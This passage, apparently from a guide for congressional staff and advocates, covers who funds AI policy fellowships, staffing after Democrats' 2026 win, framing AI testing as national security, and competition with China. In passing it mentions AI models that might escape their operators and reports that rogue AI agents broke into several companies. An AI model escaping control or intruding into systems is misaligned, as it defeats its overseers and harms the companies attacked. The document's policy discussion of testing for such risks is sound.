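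A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger figure: it says that effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic have already "deployed $5.9 billion." In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, rounded this up to $6 billion and described it all as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes."

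The Bull Moose Project's own summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, doesn't support that description. About two-thirds of the sum, $3.9 billion, is the total of Coefficient Giving's grants on every subject. Besides AI, Wikiwand's *Coefficient Giving* lists subjects including global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. Political donations come to $611 million, roughly a tenth of the sum, and include gifts from donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, whose reasons for supporting Democrats may have little to do with AI.

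The summary's claim that Moskovitz has given $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats, is better supported. His foundation is Horizon's largest known funder, so a Republican chief of staff could reasonably ask about those donations before accepting a fellow. The Bull Moose Project also has political connections. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, it shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which has received $1 million from Trump.

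Technology companies pay for influence too. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, while recorded grants to Horizon averaged about $10 million a year. The comparison is rough because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI and Horizon also pays fellows outside Congress. Fellows also work inside the offices that lobbyists have to persuade from outside, so critics can reasonably expect stricter rules for fellows.

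Companies also fund fellowships. Google's *Summer 2026 U.S. Host Organizations* lists the groups that host its policy fellows, including the libertarian Cato Institute and the left-leaning consumer group Public Knowledge.

Congress could avoid much of this dispute by paying for its own experts. Its Office of Technology Assessment advised both parties until Republicans closed it in the 1990s. Zach Graves, one of Hammond's colleagues, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute sees private fellowships as broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on them for expertise when it "can just hire it itself."

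### What fellows and host offices can do

Many offices have failed to follow even the existing disclosure rules. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 230 Senate placements that a large scientific association arranged from 2008 to 2018. Only 30 percent of these fellows had both required ethics forms on file. Compliance may have improved since then, but the Senate's forms can name the fellowship program without naming its donors, and POGO found that the House did not require such reports.

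POGO sponsors congressional fellows itself, and at the time it had one with a Republican and one with a Democrat. It publishes each fellow's pay and supervising office, and its fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. While they are in Congress, it talks to them only about pay, personnel matters and paperwork. Other programs and offices could do much the same:

1. Before the fellow starts, ask the program for its largest donors, including any who give through another fund. A Senate office must report who pays the fellow anyway, and a House office can publish the same information voluntarily.
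2. Agree in writing on what the fellow will not work on. Someone who has just left OpenAI, or still owns shares in it, should stay away from a bill to license OpenAI's models.
3. If the program's main donor has policy aims in the fellow's field, ask the chamber's ethics committee whether the fellow may work on related bills, and keep the answer.
4. Choose a permanent aide to assign and review the fellow's work. Tell the fellow not to share drafts or the member's plans with the program's staff or other fellows.

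When someone asks fellows who pays their salary, they should name the program and its main donor. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office might say, "Horizon pays my salary, and its biggest known funder is Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. The legislative director assigns my work, and I don't handle anything involving my old employer." Saying only "a nonpartisan nonprofit" would be accurate but would look evasive once the other person found out about Moskovitz.

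The host office should give reporters the same answer. If it would be embarrassed to do so, it should turn down the fellow.

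## Preparing for a change of party control

Congressional aides can do good work and still lose their jobs because the other party wins their chamber. In November 2026 Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and they will take control when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

The House count on December 3 was 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The Senate will have 56 Democrats, counting two independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans.

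### Committee money and staff

Each chamber votes on its committees' budgets early in a new Congress. House committees can spend at the previous year's rate until the end of March, so a new chair can hire before that vote. The ranking member, who leads the minority on the committee, hires the minority's staff.

The House and Senate divide committee staff between the parties differently. Under House Rule X, the minority may choose up to ten of a committee's 30 core professional staff, and by custom most House committees give it about a third of the whole staff budget. Under Senate Rule XXVII, staffing should reflect the party balance on the committee, and the minority can claim at least a third of personnel funds. Senate leaders have usually agreed on a split close to each party's share of the full Senate. The House adopts its rules anew every two years and Senate leaders renegotiate the funding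 split, so applicants should ask a committee for its current numbers.

Suppose a House committee has 60 staff, split two to one between the majority and the minority. When control passes from Republicans to Democrats, Republicans lose 20 posts and Democrats gain 20. On a Senate committee of the same size, only about six posts would change parties if staffing followed each party's share of seats, because Republicans went from 53 senators to 44.

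| Committee with 60 staff | Republican staff before | Republican staff after | Democratic staff before | Democratic staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, split two to one | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Senate, split by share of seats | 32 | 26 | 28 | 34 |

If Republicans lost the House majority, their staff on the committee would shrink from 40 to 20, and the ranking member would not choose at random who stays. The remaining 20 would have to cover the same subjects, so an aide who can handle AI, privacy and telecommunications would be safer than one who knows only AI. But Republicans would need someone to respond to the Democrats' AI bills, so an AI specialist may be safer than a colleague whose subject the new chair plans to ignore.

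Some of the 20 posts will go to aides who have spent years in members' personal offices waiting for a committee job, and others to lawyers, so not all 20 will be open to a Democratic applicant. If 12 went to investigators, the other eight staff would have to cover everything else the committee does, and one or two might work on AI. The aides who move up will leave vacancies in personal offices, and those are more realistic first jobs.

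Personal offices also change hands when a seat does. Democrats will have at least 45 more House offices than the 215 they won in 2024. Each House member may employ up to 18 permanent aides, including district staff, so roughly 800 jobs could change party, though few of them will involve much work on AI.

### The likely chairs

Democrats had not confirmed every chair by early December. According to Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles privacy and much technology law. Zoe Lofgren of California announced the day after the election that she is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House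 Science Committee*, 2026). RealClearPolitics expects Robert Garcia of California to lead the House Oversight Committee, which can investigate how agencies buy and use AI (*The 120th Congress Shapes Up*, 2026).

Seniority usually counts most in choosing Senate committee chairs, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a client guide from the law firm Jenner & Block. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the top Democrat on Judiciary. Elizabeth Warren has been the top Democrat on Banking, which oversees export controls, and CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* lists her as a likely chair. Maria Cantwell of Washington chaired Commerce until January 2025 and would be the usual choice to lead it again.

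The chair's powers also differ between the chambers. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, on their own. According to Jenner & Block, most Senate committees require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, although the new Congress can change those rules in January. A Republican aide on Senate Commerce will have some say in an investigation of an AI company, while a Republican aide on a House committee may learn of a subpoena after it has been issued.

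### What Democrats plan to do about AI

Democrats are preparing many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan, who worked with a Republican on a federal AI framework earlier in the year, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

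Democrats disagree about which AI guardrails to adopt. As early as June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group seeking compromise with Republicans and another seeking sweeping rules. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to curb superintelligence and temporarily stop new data centers. Rep. Scott Peters, a California moderate, has called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact," as Bracy recounts. An applicant who knows only that an office is Democratic could prepare for an interview with the wrong idea of its position on AI.

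Investigations will probably start before any of these bills gets far. On November 23 the chip company Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and Democratic leaders promised to investigate both the company and the Commerce Department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), which tracks such promises, reports that Warren said Nvidia still owed Congress answers about its compliance with export controls.

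### What the president keeps

Trump can veto any AI bill until January 2029, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need in each chamber to override him. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* reports that Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects them to pass some popular proposals anyway, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. An aide could therefore spend 2027 drafting an AI bill that everyone in the office expects Trump to veto. That may still be worthwhile, since a Democratic president could take up the same text in 2029, but the aide should know whether the bill is expected to become law before promising results to anyone.

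The veto also makes Republicans who understand AI useful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that because a bill would need Trump's signature, there is room for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Supporters of stricter rules would say such a law might be too weak to help. But if Democrats want a law before 2029, they will need to know what the White House would accept, and Republican aides are more likely to know.

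Trump also keeps the power to make executive-branch appointments, but the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider "none or close to no" Trump nominees in the next two years, apart from negotiated exceptions. The head of the Commerce Department's export bureau needs Senate confirmation, but the director of CAISI and most White House advisers do not, so the latter jobs are better prospects for a Republican leaving Congress.

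### Options for Republican staff

Republican committee aides should ask the incoming ranking member's staff director before the holidays whether they will have a job in January. Some feel awkward asking because it sounds disloyal, but the director has to cut staff anyway, and offering to cover two more subjects gives the director a reason to keep an aide.

Many others are looking for work at the same time. *GOP Staffers at Holiday Parties Bemoan Slow Start to 2028* (Welborn, 2026) reports that Republican staffers complained of a bad Washington job market and a slow start to the 2028 campaigns. These are secondhand remarks relayed by a conservative website, but they are to be expected after a party loses at least 45 House offices and a large share of its committee posts.

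The executive branch is the obvious place for Republican aides who lose their jobs to look, since no other part of the federal government will be hiring people because they are Republicans. An appointment there lasts two years at most unless a Republican wins in 2028, and the White House will check the applicant's record. Right-leaning think tanks let aides keep publishing on AI and stay in touch with members, but they can't hire everyone who loses a job in the same month. Aides who want to return to Congress would benefit from a post that produces public work, such as policy papers or testimony, so that a future chair can see what they did while they were away.

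Industry has more openings and pays better. Bracy notes that several large Washington law firms have begun hiring lawyers to help clients handle congressional scrutiny, and a lawyer who has run AI hearings could be valuable to them. For a year after they leave, federal law bars senior House committee aides from lobbying their old committee and senior Senate aides from lobbying anyone in the Senate. An aide's choice of employer may also affect their job prospects in 2029. Someone who defends Nvidia through a long investigation may have trouble getting hired by Democrats or by Republicans who wanted tighter export controls.

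### Options for Democratic applicants

Democratic applicants have less time than the January handover suggests. House Judiciary Democrats began seeking lawyers and professional staff the day after the election (Raw Story, *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout*, 2026). Two weeks later, the incoming majority still needed more lawyers to investigate the administration (Macagnone, *Now hiring*, 2026). Someone who starts applying in December has missed the first round, but new members are still filling their offices, and committees will probably hire again once they have their budgets in the spring.

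Former agency staff have an unusually good chance of getting congressional staff jobs. Newhouse (2026), in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, reports that lawmakers and outside experts want them because they know how federal programs work. Someone who lost an AI job at an agency in 2025 can explain which records the agency keeps and who approves purchases, which an investigator would otherwise need weeks to learn.

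AI specialists without a law degree should offer to help with investigations too. Lawyers questioning a chip company need someone who can tell whether an answer about computing power makes sense. An applicant might write, "I can read the technical documents for your export-control inquiry now, and help draft the bill that comes out of it." That offer is more useful to a committee in January than a plan for licensing AI models. Washington University in St. Louis lists DomeWatch as a job board for Democratic openings and GOPJobs for Republican ones. Applicants should also write directly to offices whose aides have just moved to committees.

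Those who don't get in can wait at left-leaning or security think tanks. Some staff there will leave for Congress this winter, which opens places for others. Researchers at these think tanks could also prepare for the next Democratic administration, which could begin as early as January 2029. Industry is a riskier place for Democrats to wait while their party is investigating technology companies, especially if they want to join those investigations later.

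### Contacts and work that outlast a chair

After a flip, the new majority's aides take over writing the witness list, which they previously had to request. Republican aides who shared drafts on time and kept their word when they were in charge can expect the same from Democrats. Those who didn't can expect less cooperation for the next two years. This also applies to Democrats, because the House could flip back in 2028. Aides who have never met anyone from the other party can start with congressional staff associations, which WashU recommends partly because they include people from both parties.

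All pending bills expire when a Congress ends, so an AI bill survives only if someone introduces it again. A bill with sponsors in both parties has a member in the new majority who can do so. Trahan's framework with Rep. Jay Obernolte has this advantage, and Obernolte's aides already know the Democratic staff who would handle a new version. A Republican who spent the same year on a preemption bill with no Democratic sponsor has no such contacts.

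Export-control work also survives a change of party control. The Republican heads of the House Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and China committees were pressing Nvidia before the handover and had arranged to interview Huang on December 1. They said his reinstatement did not erase "the national security threats and questions," according to Hendrix and Jackson. Democrats also want to investigate Nvidia, though they are keener than Republicans to investigate the administration as well. Investigators from either party could use an aide's clear notes on shipments and license decisions. Work on the AI sections of the defense bill is similarly durable, because Congress passes that bill every year whichever party is in charge.

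Talking points and plans for hearings seldom survive a change of party control. Aides who expect one should spend their last months on work that others can use, such as explanations of how a model test works or a list of agency officials who answer questions.

### How poor preparation shows

Republican aides who prepare badly for a change of party control tend to start calling think tanks in January, when the aides who called in October have already had their interviews. Their writing samples all argue for preemption, and their only references are colleagues who are also looking for work.

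The usual mistake among Democrats is to treat a large congressional majority as control of the government. If an applicant tells Pallone's staff that Congress will pass a licensing law by summer, the staff will notice that the applicant has forgotten the president's veto. Another applicant may turn down a good job in a member's personal office to wait for a committee job under an expected chair, who then hires someone else.

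By September of an election year, aides in either party should be able to name the job they would want if their party won, the job they would take if it lost, and someone they could call about each.

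## Presenting AI risk as a national security problem

An AI bill that a Democratic Congress sends to a Republican president needs reasons both can accept, and many people in AI safety see national security as the obvious one. They relied on it much more after Trump won in November 2024, but the Biden administration had already argued for testing AI models on security grounds.

### Biden's memorandum

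On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election, the Biden administration released a National Security Memorandum on AI. The nearly 40-page document dealt mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes a senior official calling the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute." The memorandum made the institute AI companies' main government contact for testing. It also gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, to look for abilities that might threaten national security. The institute was to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests of hacking ability.

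Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that making AI secure and trustworthy would "enable us to move faster," because agencies are slow to use systems they doubt. Trump's first administration had reasoned similarly. *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) points out that Trump's 2019 order on AI described safety and security concerns as barriers to adoption and asked for technical standards to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems.

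The memorandum also listed discrimination and bias among nine core AI risks that agencies had to monitor and reduce. After the election, the administration and many advocates kept making the security argument but stopped mentioning bias.

### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Vice President Vance set the new tone at a summit of world leaders and technology executives in Paris on February 11, 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, but to talk about "AI opportunity," according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and helping workers.

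Two less famous passages in Vance's Paris speech were more encouraging for people who test AI models. He said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also promised to stop hostile governments from using AI to strengthen their militaries and spread propaganda (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Advocates could still raise AI dangers with this administration, preferably dangers involving an adversary.

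On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." In the same statement, he assigned CAISI to test models for national security risks.

CAISI continued much of the old work, remaining the companies' main contact and making voluntary testing agreements with them. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It also gained new duties, including checking foreign models for backdoors and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

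The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. The list of duties does not mention discrimination or loss of control, and it does not set a number of models to test before release. The word "demonstrable" made loss of control harder to add, because in 2025 it was easier to demonstrate that a model could help a hacker than to demonstrate that it might escape its operators.

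Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, calling it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name." Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie's group hoped to work with the Commerce Department and so had reason to describe the change favorably, but the testing did continue. The renamed center, CAISI, published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In October 2026 Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks made through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

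CAISI also won Republican defenders. In June 2026, after reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, Sen. Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible. He argued that its public findings helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models and gave other researchers work to build on. He also supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. The letter, which never uses the phrase "AI safety," is a good model for anyone writing to a Republican office.

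Budd's appeal does not seem to have worked. In November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the report that Reuters relayed in October, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier, so Budd may have been appealing to officials who were already helping to run it.

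### Which proposals advisers expected to survive

Two days after the 2024 election, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety rules, published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). It predicted that Trump would repeal Biden's executive order, which might disrupt or end the institute's testing, and would make security and competition with China the main themes of AI policy. The group soon adapted its own language, calling for mandatory "national security audits" when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan.

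In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wanted to connect safety to aims Trump had already stated. He noted that Trump had described AI's dangers as scary, and he argued that the government needed its own experts to deal with them whether Trump kept, rebranded or replaced the institute. The institute had only about ten research scientists at the time, so moving them elsewhere would have been easy. Brundage also suggested prizes for safety research, modeled on the program that sped up Covid vaccines, and a federal safety law that would preempt state rules and clarify who is liable for harm.

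Some people in AI safety circles went further, recommending that new projects at least not openly oppose the administration's security and economic interests. They expected good prospects for work on chip smuggling, weapons risks and the security of AI companies, but poor prospects for safety treaties and laws that would restrict American companies.

Shaw's forecast in January 2025 was the most specific, because it went through the memorandum by subject.

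| Proposal | Forecast | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating bias as a core AI risk | Shaw: among the first things to go | Not in CAISI's 2025 duties |
| Voluntary testing of models | Shaw: may survive; Center for AI Policy: at risk | Survived, with little made public |
| Work on foreign threats to AI | Shaw: likely to continue | CAISI began testing adversaries' models |
| Mandatory security audits | Requested by the Center for AI Policy | Trump's June 2026 order kept testing voluntary |

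The forecasts have been fairly accurate. Shaw also warned that Trump might find it simpler to repeal the whole memorandum than to decide which parts to keep, and Trump replaced it in June 2026. The new memorandum, NSPM-11, moved from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first," according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it requires national security agencies to use AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." Someone worried about loss of control could quote those words to a Republican office.

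### How to make the security case

The advice from this period amounts to a method with four steps.

1. **Name the harm.** "Advanced AI poses serious risks" gives an aide nothing to work with. "This model could help a small group break into a water utility" describes something the office may already worry about.
2. **Find the agency or duty it touches.** Hacking is a matter for the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. Loss of control bears on the duty in NSPM-11 to use controllable systems. If no security agency has a duty that fits, as with bias in hiring software, use a different argument.
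3. **Keep the factual claim unchanged.** If the evidence is that a model helped testers in a laboratory, write that to everyone. Don't turn it into an imminent attack for one office and a theoretical concern for another.
4. **Drop words that signal the other party.** For a Republican office, these include "AI safety" as the name of a cause, and "equity." For a Democratic office, they include "AI dominance" and "woke." Replace each with a description of the thing itself.

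The fourth step needs regular updating. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November the Foundation for American Innovation renamed its own AI program to match. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that by December Trump was calling people who avoided the term "the enemy," although some agencies still wrote "AI."

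The order covers the executive branch, so congressional aides can use whichever term they like. Someone writing to the White House should probably use the new term, but doing so can conflict with the third step. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses the best human minds. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways, and excludes spam filters and chess programs. Calling an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence" in a memo changes the factual claim. Using the term once and then naming the specific models is safer.

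### One proposal in three versions

Suppose a bill required developers of the most capable models to give CAISI access 30 days before release. CAISI would test for hacking, weapons and control risks and publish a summary, but could not block the release.

For a Republican office that works on security:

> Hostile governments and criminals could use the most capable AI models to break into military networks, power companies and rural hospitals. The president's June 2026 order invites companies to share these models with the government early, but a company can refuse. This bill would require 30 days of access before release. CAISI, working with the NSA, would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and whether it stays under its operators' control. CAISI would publish a summary without details that could help an attacker, but it could not block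 a release.

For a Democratic office that works on consumer protection:

> The government crash-tests cars and publishes the results. No federal law requires similar tests for AI models, even though a model that helps criminals hack into a hospital can hurt patients who have never used it. This bill would require companies to give CAISI their most capable models 30 days before release. CAISI, working with the NSA, would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and whether it stays under its operators' control. CAISI could not block a release, but customers could read a summary of the results that leaves out details that could help an attacker.

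For a reader who wants a neutral account:

The bill would require developers of the most capable AI models to give CAISI access 30 days before release. CAISI, working with the NSA, would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and whether it stays under its operators' control. CAISI would publish a summary without details that could help an attacker, but it could not block a release. Supporters expect earlier warning of dangerous flaws. Opponents expect delays, costs, and a collection of sensitive information that hackers would want to steal. Thirty days may also be too short to find every danger.

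All three versions describe the tests in the same way. The office should know that the bill requires the test for control, even though an advocate would be most tempted to cut it from the Republican version because it sounds most like AI safety. The car comparison comes from ABC News, which described how federal researchers crash-test vehicles and share the results.

A simple way to check whether the framing has changed the substance is to give each version to a different colleague, ask each to list what the bill would do, and compare the lists.

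Good wording won't persuade every office. The June order says that nothing in its testing section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. A Republican who agrees may reject this bill simply because it is mandatory, and would be right to ask why the voluntary system isn't enough. One possible answer, from the Congressional Research Service, is that major developers might decline to take part.

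### Whether the framing works

No published experiment seems to have presented the same AI proposal to congressional aides in security language and in consumer language. Researchers have given members of the public articles about AI's benefits or its risks, and such articles can change people's beliefs. But an advocate needs to know which of two arguments for the same bill works better, and these studies don't show that because they compare benefits with risks.

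In the missing experiment, each aide would read one of the three versions, chosen at random, and say whether they would recommend a meeting about the bill. This would be easy to design, but finding enough aides would be harder. Punchbowl News surveyed 85 in November 2025, enough for about 28 per version. With groups that small, if half of the aides who read one version said yes, the share saying yes to another would have to be about 35 points higher for researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 aides per version, or twice as many to measure it separately in each party. The larger experiment would need about 2,400 aides in total, a fifth of all those on Capitol Hill.

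Polls suggest that the word "safety" doesn't bother most Republican voters. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. Because the question combined the two, some respondents may have cared only about data security. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats. The phrase "AI safety" may bother Republican voters less than it bothers people in Washington who associate it with Biden or effective altruism.

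Leaving out bias may also win less Republican support than advocates expect. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys of local officials by Hatz and colleagues, being a Republican had an estimated effect of −0.39 on support for bias audits in hiring, −0.36 on support for AI regulation in general, and −0.31 on support for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. If members of Congress think similarly, a bill without bias audits would still face most of the opposition that AI regulation generally faces.

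The best real-world evidence for the security framing is Trump's order of June 2, 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw the order and NSPM-11 as a turn toward caution. Many people had expected less caution from the administration, which had gone to Paris to talk about opportunity.

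But the framing may have had little to do with it. The administration was responding to fears of AI-enabled hacking, and when it finalized the voluntary tests in August, rogue AI agents had recently broken into several companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Security language probably made it easier for Republicans to respond to such dangers without reviving Biden's order. But it didn't protect the details, such as the 90 days of access that an earlier draft asked for, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

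### What security language leaves out

Shortly after the 2024 election, Brian Chen of Data & Society argued against this framing in *Silicon Valley's Embrace of National Security Will be All-Encompassing Under Trump* (2024). He said officials under Biden had already used security as "rhetorical cover" to avoid protecting people from harmful technology, and that the rules for AI in national security agencies were full of exceptions. CSIS describes a large exception under which an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Those agencies decide, for example, who goes on a watchlist, so people wrongly put on one would have had little protection.

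Civil liberties groups think Trump's replacement is worse. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Lutnick expressed a similar suspicion from the right when he complained about the "guise of national security." He thought officials had used security to justify regulation, while Chen thought they had used it to escape regulation. Either of them could reasonably distrust an advocate who first raised national security in November 2024.

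One reply is that no single argument has to cover every harm. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would also require tests of some AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service, so people who care most about discrimination can support testing through that bill. Labor advocates can quote Vance's promise to help workers. This reply is convincing as long as security advocates don't trade away other people's protections. If a Republican office offers to support a testing bill in return for deleting its bias audits, an advocate who never mentioned bias will find it too easy to agree, and should first ask the groups that wanted the audits.

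Secrecy is harder to avoid, because security agencies classify information. It keeps outsiders from judging whether a test is any good. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published its August testing framework. The administration later refused to release key documents about the framework despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

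Supporters of classified tests reply that publishing a model's best hacking techniques would help hackers. That justifies withholding the techniques, but not the rules for choosing which models to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept what AI systems produce on "institutional faith." Anyone making a security case for testing should include a public summary in the first draft, because Budd's letter suggests some Republicans would support it.

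### Being honest about the main worry

Many people in AI safety worry most about losing control of AI systems. If they talk only about foreign hackers to a Republican office, they may mislead an aide about why they want a bill, even if everything they say is true. An aide who later learns their main concern, perhaps from an opponent of the bill, will wonder what else they left out.

Such framing can also produce the wrong policy. The June order selects models for early access by their hacking ability, which is what advocates would have asked for if they had talked only about hacking. A model that was hard to control but mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

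The usual defense of leading with national security is that everyone in politics puts the most relevant reason first. A farm lobbyist who wants cheaper fuel talks about food prices to a member of Congress from a city, and nobody calls it a lie. This defense is good when the speaker believes the reason and would support the proposal for that reason alone. An advocate can check by asking, "Would I still want this bill if foreign hacking were the only danger?" Leading with hacking is fair if the answer is yes; otherwise, the advocate should tell the office their main worry in the first meeting.

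Even an advocate who passes that test shouldn't dodge a direct question. If an aide asks about their biggest worry, the advocate could say, "I worry most about losing control of these systems, though I know many experts disagree. I brought up hacking because your committee covers it, and I'd support the bill for that reason alone." Some offices will then lose interest, but an aide who stays interested can defend the bill when a colleague calls it an AI safety project in disguise.

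Advocates should also assume that both parties' offices will compare what they have been told, especially when negotiating over the same bill. An advocate who would be embarrassed if the Republican office saw the version written for the Democratic office should rewrite one of them before sending either.

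## Arguing from competition with China

Competition with China is one of the few arguments for an AI policy that an aide can make to either party in the same words. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race," and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both, along with many similar statements from politicians and companies.

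The two parties draw different conclusions from competition with China. Cruz said that to win, the United States had to out-innovate China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Democrats more often say that good guardrails help the United States lead. Chuck Schumer warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and write the rules for AI.

Staying ahead of China is a goal, and people can use it to argue for or against almost any AI policy.

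| Policy | How it might help the US compete | How it might hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | China has less computing power to train models | China builds its own chips, and US chipmakers lose customers |
| Stronger security at AI companies | Spies can't copy the best models | Extra checks slow researchers down |
| Government tests before release | Testers find flaws before hostile governments do | Rivals keep working while a US model waits |
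| Preemption of state AI laws | Companies spend less time on compliance | Dangerous flaws go unnoticed if Congress puts nothing in the laws' place |

OpenAI and Google both cited competition with China when they argued against state AI laws in 2025. OpenAI told the White House that state rules might undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption. An advocate of safety testing who persuades an office that beating China matters most may therefore also make that office more receptive to people who want fewer rules.

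### The GAIN AI Act

Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to turn the argument into law with the GAIN AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner, his office had already worked with that of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, while hosting a Horizon fellow. The two offices drafted letters about Nvidia's relationship with China and its alleged role in exploiting gaps in export controls. When Banks introduced the act as a standalone bill in November 2025, Democrats Warren, Schumer and Chris Coons and Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick joined as sponsors.

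The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covered advanced data center chips going to China and other "countries of concern." Suppose Nvidia had wanted to sell 10,000 of these chips to the Chinese company Alibaba. The bill would have worked like this:

1. Nvidia posts a public notice and gives American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
2. If an American buyer wants some or all of them, and takes real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days, Nvidia must give that buyer preference.
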